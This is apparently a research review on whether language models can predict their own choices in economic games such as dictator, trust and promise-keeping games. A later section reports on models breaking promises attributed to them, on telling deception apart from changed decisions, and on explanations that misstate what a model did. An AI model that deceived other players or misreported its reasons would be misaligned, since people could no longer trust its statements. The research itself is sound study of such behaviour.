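| Phi 4 | 52 | 45 | 54 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 54 | 51 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

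The two Mistral Small models and Llama 4 Scout advise Player A to keep nearly everything, but give about half when they take the role themselves. Phi 4, Mistral v0.3 and OLMo 2 stay near half in all three versions, and Google's Gemma 3 never gives anything.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, found an even larger difference in the ultimatum game, which works like the dictator game except that the second player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92 percent of a $10 pot when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20 percent when it advised a person. An offer is partly tactical, because a low one invites rejection, so it measures generosity less cleanly than dictator giving does. But fear of rejection can hardly explain an offer of 92 percent. A DeepSeek model, GPT-5 mini and a smaller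 Llama also recommended less as advisers than they offered when playing for themselves.

An adviser has a sensible reason to be stingier, since the money belongs to someone else who asked for help with it. Andric's framing therefore probably made some models choose altruistically less often, and so widened the gap. We don't know by how much, because Andric didn't test a version in which the model itself pays.

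So the study supports a narrower finding, that nearly every model describes itself in altruistic terms, and how strongly it does so is at best a weak guide to how altruistically it chooses compared with other models. It does not establish that models overestimate their own generosity by 12 points, or that 75 percent of them overestimate it. Grok 4 Fast had the second-highest self-rating of the 24 models and the fourth-lowest rate of altruistic choices, and those rankings are the same under any conversion formula. Andric recommends that developers ask models to predict their own behavior in the same situations in which they measure it. That would be a self-forecast in the strict sense, which the study did not collect.

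### When every choice is the same

Andric's pilot scenarios offered a selfish, an altruistic and a balanced option. Every model chose the balanced option every time.

When the models could choose a balanced option, they chose it in every run. A forecast of "balanced" would therefore always have been right. But like a forecast of an even split, it would not have shown that a model can predict its own choices, because anyone could have guessed it. Andric removed the middle option to make the models differ, and they did. As a result, the main study measures what models do without the option they had all preferred. A model that describes itself as fairly generous might well have been describing the balanced option.

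In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o divide $100 in a dictator game. It gave exactly $50 in all 100 runs, even at a temperature of 1.0, which doesn't suppress variation. Across five decisions in four economic games, they also calculated each model's standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from the average) as a fraction of the range of possible answers. It was 0.03 for DeepSeek V3, 0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.23 for people. The human spread comes from differences between individuals. Repeated runs of a small model can produce a similar spread, while the larger models behave more like one person making nearly the same choice each time.

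A model's choice can be hard to guess even if it never changes. Gemma 3 gave nothing in every version of the game that Cook and colleagues tried, so its choices varied even less than GPT-4o's. But an outsider wouldn't expect a chatbot to give nothing, so a correct forecast from Gemma would have been some evidence of self-knowledge, unlike GPT-4o's forecast that it would give half.

### How far the wording, the stakes and the recipient move the amount

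Models usually split the money evenly in a plain dictator game, and Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B all gave more than people did. Einwiller and colleagues found that when models didn't split the money evenly, they usually gave more than half, and the versions of Grok, Gemini and Llama they tested often gave away most of it. Models may give this much because they overestimate human generosity and copy it, since *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) found that GPT-4's forecasts of human giving were well above what people gave.

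The models' explanations also suggest that some of them are recalling research about a different game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That finding comes from the ultimatum game, whereas the recipient in a dictator game cannot refuse. Gemma 3 seems to have made the same mistake but offered very little, on the grounds that the other player would take something over nothing. A model that confuses the two games when it plays may well confuse them when it forecasts too, and its forecast would then be right because it made the same mistake both times.

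Zhang and colleagues changed how much Llama 3.1 8B gave by altering one word in its instructions. The model gave 49.1 percent when told it was generous, 46.4 percent with no such description, and 22.1 percent when told it was selfish. The most it will give on average seems to be close to an even split, so instructions can lower its giving much more than raise it. Cook and colleagues found that models tended to keep more when the division of money was presented as a currency exchange.

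Models' answers also depend on the answer format. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of number with a list of 21 options, the answers changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons (four models, five decisions each). A researcher who collected forecasts as open numbers but had models make their choices from a list could mistake this effect for a failure of self-knowledge.

Findings on how the size of the pot affects models' offers are mixed. Cook and colleagues saw no meaningful effect on any of their models' dictator offers, but Einwiller and colleagues found one in Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the ultimatum game, Araujo and Uhlig raised the pot from $10 to $10,000 in tenfold steps. With each step, the share offered fell by about 13 percentage points for the smaller Llama, rose by about 6 for Gemma 3, and did not change for GPT-5 mini.

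Offers also depended on the recipient. The DeepSeek model offered about 27 points more to a person than to another AI, whereas Gemma 3 offered about 24 points less. Averaged over all conditions, offers ranged from 7.5 percent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for the smaller Llama, so "models split evenly" is a poor summary when the other player can refuse.

When given the same prompt, however, most of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment answered much the same way in all 50 runs. That is encouraging for self-forecasts because the behavior is regular enough to predict. A model that reads the exact prompt needs only to know how it reacts to such prompts to forecast its choice.

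### The test that is missing

A recent experiment comes close to the missing comparison, though it did not ask models to forecast their choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play 24 characters with different priorities and complete two kinds of task. The first was a set of 15 standard tests that economists use to measure preferences, such as concern for other people's income. The second was a set of three games in which such concerns conflict with the player's own payoff. Players pay into a shared fund in one game, pay to avert a collective loss in another, and draw on a common resource that can run out in the third.

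The researchers used a model's choices in each task to estimate how much weight it put on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Their method allowed for mistakes, such as planning only one step ahead, so that it would not count them as selfishness. The weights from one game helped predict choices in the other games, but the weights from the standard tests did not consistently predict choices in the games.

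Both kinds of task record choices, so this does not test self-forecasts. It does suggest that the values a model shows in a simple setting, where nothing conflicts with them, can be a poor guide to how it acts when its own payoff is at stake. Self-descriptions like those Andric collected resemble the game even less than a standard test does, so I expect them to predict behavior in the game less well.

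Testing this directly would take little compute, since Cook and colleagues needed only 120 short answers per model to measure giving. A researcher could show the same model the exact text of each prompt in a separate conversation and ask in how many of 100 runs it would give nothing, half or some other amount. The switch from advising to playing would be a good first case, because it raises Mistral Small 3.1's giving from 1 percent of the pot to 44 percent. A model that forecast "half" for both would be making the same mistake as the people in Balcetis and Dunning's jigsaw study, who expected to help just as readily in a group as alone.

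## Can a model foresee what it will do in a trust game?

The role-play study by Mannekote and colleagues comes closer to the missing test, although its forecasts are about invented characters in a trust game. It used three openly available models from 2024: Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters.

### Forecasting how fifty characters will play

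Each model played the sender as 50 characters, each with $10 to send or keep. The researchers then grouped the characters by each of nine traits, such as age, education and openness to experience, and ranked the groups by the average amount they sent. The groups for political views ranged from extremely liberal to extremely conservative.

In separate prompts, the model forecast each ranking in three ways:

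- It ranked the groups by "interpersonal trust", with no mention of a game.
- It ranked them by interpersonal trust after reading the rules of the trust game.
- It read the rules and estimated how many dollars each group would send on average, and how much the amounts would vary within the group.

Mannekote and colleagues scored the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the forecast order matches the order in the simulation and −1 when it is exactly reversed. The score is coarse because most traits have few groups. With three groups, swapping two adjacent groups lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. US citizenship has only two groups, so a random guess would get a perfect score half the time.

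The researchers also compared how much each trait mattered in the forecasts and in the simulation. They used eta-squared, the share of the variation in amounts sent that comes from differences between the groups. An eta-squared of 0.10 means the trait accounts for 10 percent of the variation. The gap is the difference between the forecast eta-squared and the simulated one.

The table shows the median rank correlation across the nine traits, with the median gap in brackets.

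| Question | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by trust, no rules | 0.80 (0.02) | 0.49 (0.01) | 0.80 (0.09) |
| Rank by trust, with rules | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.09) |
| Estimate dollars, with rules | 0.83 (0.10) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.21) |

The original table labels its columns G22, L7I and L8I. L7I is Llama 3.1 70B, though the label could be misread as a model with 7 billion parameters. A later table in the same paper uses full names and repeats the medians from the second row in the same order, with 0.50 under Llama 3.1 70B.

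Reading the rules did not improve the models' forecasts. The median correlation fell by half for Gemma and the smaller Llama and hardly changed for the larger one. So the forecasts can't be failing mainly because the models imagined a different game.

The results varied more by trait than by question. Every model ranked the three levels of openness to experience correctly under every question. For education, every correlation was negative, from −0.10 to −0.60.

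Some of these errors may be unavoidable. Among 50 characters in five groups, a trait with no effect would still account for about 8 percent of the variation by chance (4/49). If a trait has little effect, the order of its groups in the simulation is mostly luck, and no forecaster could predict it. Mannekote and colleagues did not estimate a noise ceiling, the best score possible given this randomness, so it isn't clear how far short of it the models fell.

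### Why dollar estimates exaggerate the effect of traits

Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking for a dollar amount ranks the groups more accurately. The medians support this only for Gemma, and only by 0.03 over the plain trust question. The averages of the nine published correlations support it more clearly for two models. Gemma averaged 0.76 for dollar amounts, against 0.58 for the trust question without the rules and 0.38 for the one with them. The larger Llama averaged 0.49, against 0.14 and 0.34. The smaller Llama did worst when asked for a dollar amount, by both median and average.

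Models probably forecast better when asked for dollars because the simulation records dollars. "Interpersonal trust" is an attitude, and a group can be trusting without sending more money. For political views, Gemma and the larger Llama scored 0.40 when they ranked by trust and 1.00 when they estimated dollars.

But the dollar estimates made traits look far too important. The gap was about 0.55 for openness in all three models and 0.40 to 0.49 for conscientiousness. The published gaps don't show whether the models overestimated or underestimated the effects, but an underestimate is implausible. When the same models described effects with labels such as "small" and "medium", the gaps for openness were at most 0.13, so the true effect can't have been very large.

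In one sample answer, for example, the model estimated that extremely liberal people would send $6.50 on average, slightly liberal people $5.50, slightly conservative people $4.50 and extremely conservative people $3.50, with standard deviations between $1.50 and $2.50. Each number seems reasonable, but together they imply that politics accounts for 23 percent of the variation in how much people send, which is a lot for one of many traits.

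For both Llama models, the estimates imply that openness and conscientiousness together explain more than 100 percent of the variation, which is impossible because the researchers assigned the traits independently. The wording of the question may explain part of this, since it asked the model to imagine an experiment that examines one trait while controlling for other factors. A single trait could account for most of the variation in such an experiment because little else varies, but in the simulation everything varied at once.

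The results also depended on the size of the pot. An appendix repeats the test with $44 and $100. When the models ranked by trust without the rules, the smaller Llama's average correlation rose from 0.48 at $10 to 0.86 at $100, while Gemma's fell from 0.50 to −0.14. Mannekote and colleagues nevertheless call consistency relatively stable for most models.

### Showing a model its own forecasts

Researchers who simulate people want to correct a model that acts against its own stated expectations. Mannekote and colleagues put those expectations into the prompt as a list of sentences about which groups are more trusting, then had the model play the characters again. They also tried altered lists, whose rankings had a correlation of either 0.80 or 0.20 with the model's own. The table shows the correlation between the ranking in the prompt and the ranking in the simulation. The first row, where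 the prompt had no list, uses the model's own forecast instead.

| Ranking in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Strongly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two Llama models matched their own forecasts much better after reading them, which is why forecasts and choices need separate conversations.

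The Llama models were not simply obeying the list, because then they would have followed the altered lists too. Perhaps a model's own list reinforced an order that its characters already tended toward. Noise is another possible explanation, because without it, it is hard to explain why the smaller Llama matched the strongly altered list better than the slightly altered one.

### Forecasting several rounds ahead

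The second experiment was closer to a self-forecast. The researchers gave the model one character and six rounds of the trust game against a program that returned at most $1, $3 or $5 per round, however much the model sent. They asked the model, "How much money will you send to the other player" in a given round, then ran the game and measured the average distance between the forecast and the amount sent.

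The error grew with the round number in seven of the nine pairings of model and partner. The exceptions were the smaller Llama's games against the $3 and $5 partners, where the error stayed flat or fell slightly. Mannekote and colleagues interpret this as forecasts getting worse the further ahead they look. But according to their method section, the model forecasts each round just before playing it, so every forecast would look only one round ahead. Later rounds may instead simply be harder to predict.

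The forecasting prompt also stated the partner's rule, which the published playing prompt leaves out, so the player had to work it out from the results of earlier rounds. This difference should have caused the largest errors at the start, before the player had seen much, so it doesn't explain why the errors grew.

Some forecasts relied on faulty reasoning about the game. One character, a 25-year-old from Arkansas, faced the partner that returned up to $5. Sending $2 would have given the partner $6 and brought back $5, a profit of $3 in every round. The model forecast $3 in two rounds and nothing in the other four. Its explanation for round 4 contained two contradictory claims, that the partner had consistently returned $5 and that no money had come back yet.

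The researchers report only absolute error, so we can't tell whether the models forecast more trust than they showed. The experiment provides no evidence for or against an idealizing bias.

### What a character's play can show about the model

The first experiment mostly measured whether a model's role-play of people matches its description of how people behave. Two of its three questions addressed the model as a researcher studying trust, and none asked how the model itself would act. In this report's terms, the answers are human forecasts, and the "choices" are imitations of people. The second experiment's questions used "you", but the word referred to the 25-year-old from Arkansas or a similar persona.

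A model can be bad at playing characters and still accurately predict how much it would send as itself. The reverse is also possible, so neither the size of the errors nor the rankings carry over to self-forecasts. The study does show that a model's stated expectations about behavior don't reliably determine the behavior it produces, even in a simple game whose rules it has been given. It also shows that a model can order cases correctly while badly misjudging the size of the differences between them.

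Assigning a model a persona can also greatly change how it plays. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. In a single round, ChatGPT-4 sent 23 percent of its points when told to be selfish and 73 percent when told to be unselfish. Changing the persona had about 2 to 2.5 times as much effect as changing the model.

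Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested whether a model's expectations about receivers predict how it behaves as a receiver, without assigning it a persona. They showed a model the results of five earlier games and asked what share of the money the next receiver would return. They used the answer to generate five new results, showed it those and asked again, 30 times in all. The influence of the starting numbers fades, so the answers settle on what the model expects by default.

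GPT-4.1 then played the receiver after seeing one earlier game. The researchers predicted its returns by combining its default expectation with that game. The predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with what it returned and a typical error of 12 percentage points. Replacing the model's expectation with published averages for human players gave the same correlation and a typical error of 13 points. A starting point that treated every share as equally likely gave a correlation of 0.79. So most of the correlation came from the one game GPT-4.1 had just seen, and using its own expectations instead of the human averages improved the predictions little.

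### How models play as themselves

Without a persona, the three chatbots that Ou and colleagues tested sent about half of their points in a single round, as people did. As receivers, they returned between 23 and 32 percent of all the points they held, compared with 17 percent for the human participants. The amounts the models sent also varied about half as much as the amounts people sent. The comparison is limited because the human participants were 82 women, each model played 30 games against itself per request, and the chatbots are long out of date.

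*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) covers more recent models, which differ far more from one another. The 25 models played 38 games, including a standard trust game, a repeated one and a related game about wages and effort. Their scores on a trust index from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the average trust score for each company's models next to how often they cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

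| Company | Models | Trust index | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | 0.59 | 19.9 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 0.57 | 55.2 |
| Mistral | 1 | 0.50 | 37.5 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0.45 | 49.4 |
| Google | 6 | 0.44 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.41 | 33.8 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0.40 | 28.3 |

Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its trust and cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason did. Meta's only entry, Llama 3.3 70B, has the highest average for trust and the lowest for cooperation. If it described itself as generally cooperative or generally uncooperative, it would be wrong about one kind of game. The figures for the most advanced models are imprecise, because each played only once per game against each programmed opponent.

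Models from the same company can also differ sharply. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time, while GPT-5 Nano did so 1.5 percent of the time. A newer model that predicted its own behavior from descriptions of its predecessors could be badly wrong.

Reasoning before answering made little difference to cooperation in the models that Affonso tested with and without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with reasoning and 39.8 percent without. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) found in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* that reasoning models did behave differently from one another, depending on the goal in the prompt. Each model played ten rounds as the sender against a program that returned none, half or all of the tripled money.

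When told to maximize profit, OpenAI's o1-mini earned 33 percent of the possible maximum against the partner that returned everything. A player earns that much by keeping its $10 every round, which yields $100 instead of the $300 it would get by sending everything. In a published excerpt of its reasoning, o1-mini treated the game as a single round, although the prompt stated how many rounds were left. DeepSeek-R1 first sent small amounts to test the partner and earned 75 percent. When told to seek risk, OpenAI's o3-mini earned nothing against the partner that returned nothing, so it must have sent everything every round. A forecast by o3-mini of its own choices could be right under one of these goals and completely wrong under another.

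The partner's record matters too. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust, compares a "prosocial" and an "antisocial" version of a model. When neither version had a record of the partner, the prosocial one expected more money back and sent more. After ten exchanges in which the partner repaid its trust, the antisocial version sent $7.30 of its $10 to a person described in general terms but $3.70 to someone who used an AI assistant. The prosocial version sent about $8.60 to both.

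After a record of three exploitative exchanges, both versions sent nothing. After a record of ten, the antisocial version still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial version sent $4.30. Most observers would expect a longer record of exploitation to reduce trust further, so a prosocial model that correctly forecast this increase would have given evidence of self-knowledge.

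## Do models foresee when they will lie or break a promise?

A player who announces a move before making it gives a kind of self-forecast, so a broken announcement looks like a wrong forecast. The comparison holds only if the player chose the announcement. Even then, the announcement may be a tactic, because a player who plans to take the most fish from a shared lake gains by promising to take few. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding.

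*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often nine models break their announcements, but the researchers wrote each announcement and presented it in the prompt as something the model had already said. The results therefore show whether models keep a promise attributed to them, but not whether they can forecast their own choices.

### Six games with a public promise

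The models played six games in groups of three, four or five. Three games offer two options. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, a volunteer earns nothing, everyone else earns $1 if somebody volunteers, and each player loses $5 if nobody does. In the other three games, players pick a number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to catch from a lake that collapses if the total exceeds three fish per player.

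Each model read the rules, its own announcement and the announcements of the other players, and then chose in private. The prompt also told it to maximize its payout. Shi and colleagues put every model through all the distinct combinations of announcements, asked five times at a temperature of 1.0, and took the most common answer as the decision. They count any decision that differs from the announcement as a lie and sort the lies by who gains:

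- A win-win lie raises the player's payoff without harming the group.
- A selfish lie raises the player's payoff at the group's expense.
- An altruistic lie helps the group without raising the player's payoff.
- A sabotaging lie helps neither.

Suppose three players share the lake, which can bear a catch of nine fish. The model has announced that it will catch 2 and the others have announced 4 each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is 10, the lake collapses and nobody earns anything. If the model catches only 1, it saves the lake and earns 1. This counts as a win-win lie, though most people would call it a sensible correction.

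On average, the models told a win-win lie 72.9 percent of the time when one was available, compared with 38.4 percent for selfish lies, 27.7 percent for altruistic lies and 19.3 percent for sabotaging lies. Shi and colleagues also collected a short explanation of each choice and had GPT-5.1 rate how far the model acknowledged the broken promise. The first column of figures below shows how often each model broke its announcement. The other two, calculated from the published counts, show the share of those cases in which the model's explanation never mentioned the announcement, and the share in which the model openly acknowledged breaking it or reasoned about it strategically.

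| Model | Announcements broken (%) | Never mentioned (%) | Openly discussed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2 | 39 | 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7 | 83 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 63.9 | 45 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9 | 42 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6 | 26 | 34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.6 | 19 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.5 | 81 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.0 | 47 | 17 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4 | 59 | 5 |
| All nine | 56.6 | 50 | 16 |

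### What a player that ignores its promise would score

The average lying rate of 56.6 percent should be compared with the 66.7 percent expected from a player that ignored its own announcements. Because the researchers assigned every possible announcement equally often, such a player would match its announcement by chance half the time in the three games with two options and a sixth of the time in the three games with six. It would therefore "lie" 50 percent of the time in the first group of games and 83.3 percent in the second. GPT-5 mini's rate was 66.7 percent at every group size.

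Ignoring the announcement also follows from the prompt's instructions. A player's payoff depends on its own move and the other players' moves, so a player that only wants to maximize its payout has no reason to consider what it said earlier. A model that treats its promise as binding would have a rate of 0, and one that disregards it would have a rate of about 67. Most of the models are near the top of that range, and only Qwen3 30B is below the midpoint.

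Results differ widely between games, which the averages don't show. In the public goods game, each player can put tokens into a pool that the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally among the players. With three players, each token returns half a token to the player who put it in. Qwen3 30B contributed exactly the announced amount in every case, while Qwen3 235B contributed less whenever the announced amount was above zero.

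Some of the broken promises benefited nobody. The El Farol game pays $10 to players who go to a bar if fewer than half of the players go, and costs them $5 otherwise. Staying home pays nothing. With three players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of its announcement in all six possible cases, gaining in three and losing in three, so neither honesty nor a desire for money explains the pattern.

Taking the most common of five answers also hides variation between runs. A model that broke its promise in two of five runs counts as having kept it, so the resulting figures cannot be used to check a forecast such as "in 40 of 100 runs". Qwen3 30B gave the same answer all five times in only 22 percent of cases, compared with 93 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

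The results don't show that models that break assigned promises would also break their own, though Shi and colleagues argue that they probably would. If GPT-5 mini could write its own announcement, it might announce what it was going to do and never break its word. It might also promise a large contribution to draw the others in, then keep its tokens every time.

### Asking about one particular intention

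Models may use announcements in games as tactics, so a researcher can instead ask for intentions privately, in a questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) took its questions from the theory of planned behavior, a psychological theory in which the best predictor of an act is the intention to perform that particular act. A broad personality item reads "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The corresponding intention item names the situation and the action: "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions of this kind correlate with behavior at about 0.47, while the correlation for broad traits rarely exceeds 0.20.

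The study tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.1, on four tasks. In the card game, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, each of which may bring a reward or a penalty. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, sees a contrary opinion and answers again. In the implicit-bias task, it pairs social groups with good and bad words. In the honesty task, it answers factual questions, states its confidence and later states its confidence again. The honesty task measures whether a model claims to know more than it does, but unlike the die roll, it gives the model no incentive to lie.

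For each task, the questionnaire asked about two contrasting policies, such as relying on one's own judgment and deferring when uncertain. The researchers repeated this under 27 combinations of temperature, system prompt and random seed, which gave about 54 pairs of self-rating and behavior per model. They had each model do the task both in the same conversation as the questionnaire and in a fresh one, and compared the results. Neither the questions nor the task asked the model to be consistent.

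The table shows the correlation between self-rating and behavior in each arrangement. The last two columns show how well a model's self-ratings, and its behavior, matched across the two arrangements.

| Task | Link, same conversation | Link, separate conversations | Stability of self-rating | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
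| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

The honesty figures use ratings of how good the policy is, which predicted behavior better than ratings of intention did (0.56 in the same conversation). The negative figures for implicit bias mean that models reporting a stronger intention to sort without bias later sorted more by stereotype. This is similar to what an idealizing bias in self-reports would produce.

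### Agreement with text already on the page

The sycophancy row shows why a model's self-report and the behavioral test should be run in separate conversations. When both were in the same conversation, the link between self-ratings and behavior was as strong as it is in people. In separate conversations the link disappeared, although the self-ratings changed much less than the behavior did.

After the models had answered questions about independent judgment, almost none of them switched their answer to the moral dilemma in the same conversation. Without the questionnaire, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 switched in roughly 75 to 100 percent of cases. An independent answer is the natural continuation of a page of statements in favor of independent judgment. Someone who asked these models about sycophancy and then tested them in the same conversation would have concluded that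 they were both independent and self-aware.

Kocielnik and colleagues describe a second reason a model's self-rating can match its behavior when both are in the same context. A model that tends to go along with its prompt may endorse whichever policy the questionnaire presents and then act on it. The self-rating then reflects the policy in the question rather than a lasting trait of the model.

Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-rating and behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations. For Qwen3 235B, the overall correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models characters to play made their self-ratings more consistent from one conversation to the next, but it did not restore the correlation for any model, and it lowered the correlation for honesty from 0.53 to 0.38.

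The pooled figure overstates even the honesty result. In separate conversations, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.86, while seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. The pooling method gives extra weight to correlations near 1. If the other eight had all been zero, it would still have given 0.44, compared with 0.25 for a plain average.

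Correlations as high as 0.97 may not reflect detailed self-knowledge. Each set of 54 pairs mixes two policies, so the correlation will be high whenever a model gives higher ratings to the policy it scores better on, which requires only one correct guess between two options. Kocielnik and colleagues call the honesty finding provisional because its two policies (matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable) aren't opposites, so one of their robustness checks doesn't apply.

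### Broad self-descriptions predict even less

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much of the same team, used two broad questionnaires. One measured the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other measured self-regulation, or how well someone controls their own conduct. The study covered 18 models, but six had not yet been trained to act as assistants rather than just predict text, and the researchers tested only the other 12 on behavior. The tasks were similar to those in the later study.

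About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. For example, agreeable people tend to conform, but models that rated themselves agreeable were not reliably more likely to do so.

This standard is stricter than necessary for judging self-forecasts. A trait that always predicted a model's conduct in the opposite direction from the human one would count as a failure, even though a developer could still use it to forecast the model's behavior. The 24 percent figure is also well above the 5 percent of links that would usually look significant by chance, so the self-ratings probably had some connection with behavior, but nobody could have known its direction in advance.

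Qwen3 235B was the exception, with 82 percent of its links in the human direction. But its link also collapsed the most when the later study separated the conversations, so its success may not carry over to other measures. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves far more agreeable but gave way to a contrary opinion about as often as before.

Kocielnik and colleagues also ran the Big Five questionnaire in the same conversation as the tasks, where the model could see its earlier text and the questionnaire should have been most predictive. The best correlations for honesty, sycophancy and the card game were only 0.06 to 0.07. A general statement such as "I am cautious" is consistent with turning over almost any number of cards, so it would give little guidance even to a model that tried to match its own text.

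### The missing die-roll forecast

No published study appears to have asked a model how honestly it would report a die roll and then had it report one. The task is well tested in people. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people read advice written by a human or an AI and then reported a private die roll. The paper notes that lying in this task correlates with fare dodging and skipping work. Nobody seems to have checked whether a model that lies about a die roll also lies in other situations.

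A researcher could easily test this by putting a die roll in the prompt, promising more points for higher reports, and recording how often the model inflates the number. In a separate conversation, the same model would read the exact prompt and predict in how many of 100 runs it would report a number higher than the roll. Suppose the model reports a 6 in a fifth of its runs, whatever the die shows, and tells the truth in the rest. Its average report would be 4.0, and it would score 0.2 on the scale where people average 0.234. One in six of those reported 6s would be true, so it would lie in about 17 percent of runs. If it had forecast that it would never lie, it would have underestimated its lying by about 17 percentage points.

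If a model never lies in a test, correctly predicting that it won't lie would prove little about its foresight. The test therefore needs to put models under enough pressure that they sometimes lie, as the MASK benchmark does. A later section covers models' forecasts of their own behavior on MASK, collected by Blandfort and Pawar.

### Failed forecast, changed decision or deception?

A model that announces it will volunteer and then doesn't may have misjudged itself, changed its mind or intended to mislead. The announcement and the choice are the same in all three cases, but a private forecast, collected in a separate conversation where the model has nobody to influence, would help distinguish them.

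| Explanation | Private forecast | Public announcement | New information before the choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed forecast | "I will volunteer" | Volunteer | None | Doesn't volunteer |
| Changed decision | "I will volunteer unless someone else does" | Volunteer | Another player promises to volunteer | Doesn't volunteer |
| Deception | "I won't volunteer" | Volunteer | None | Doesn't volunteer |

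The model mispredicted its own conduct only in the first case. Deception requires an accurate private forecast that contradicts the announcement. A model can therefore break many promises and still forecast its own choices very well.

If a model breaks a promise because it changed its decision, the change should depend on what the other players announce. A researcher can test for this by keeping the model's announcement fixed and varying theirs. To test for deception, a researcher can compare announcements that others will read with announcements that nobody will read. A model that promises to volunteer only when others will read the promise is using it to persuade them.

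Shi and colleagues examined the models' explanations and concluded that most models break promises without any stated awareness of doing so, which they attribute to unreflective pursuit of the payoff. Their counts support this for all nine models only if neutral phrases such as "reconsidering" are treated as showing no awareness. If those phrases are treated as showing awareness, only four of the nine models showed no awareness in most cases. The prompt also asked for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered its promise without mentioning it in a one-sentence answer.

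The explanations are unreliable in other ways. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 5 fish after an announcement of 0 and explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The researchers had written that announcement, so the model gave a motive for something it had not done. In another example, Qwen3 30B is recorded as catching 5 fish after announcing 0, but it explained that catching more would violate its promise and that 0 was the best choice. Either the model contradicted itself or the explanation was recorded with the wrong decision.

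Reasoning written before the choice may be better evidence of whether a model foresees its deception. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) used two-option games in which a model's action can differ from its message. In one, the model earns 20 points if it picks the same option as its opponent, and the opponent earns 20 if they pick different options, so a truthful message could make the model lose. Reasoning models wrote significantly longer chains of thought in rounds where their message and action differed. They may have been working out how to mislead their opponent, or they may have announced a move, thought further and found a better one.

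A model's announcements and choices can differ by chance, without any motive to deceive. Suppose a model announces that it will volunteer in 60 percent of runs and actually volunteers in 60 percent of runs, but its choice doesn't depend on its announcement. The two would differ in 48 percent of games (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A researcher would have to subtract these chance mismatches before counting any of the rest as lies.

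## Do models forecast themselves better than they forecast people?

A model like GPT-4o, which split the money evenly in every run of a dictator game, is easy to forecast. People vary far more. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* reports the full distribution of gifts in 41 dictator experiments, where 34.7 percent of people gave nothing, 25.9 percent gave half and 8.5 percent gave everything. A forecaster who predicts the same amount for everyone will therefore be wrong about most people.

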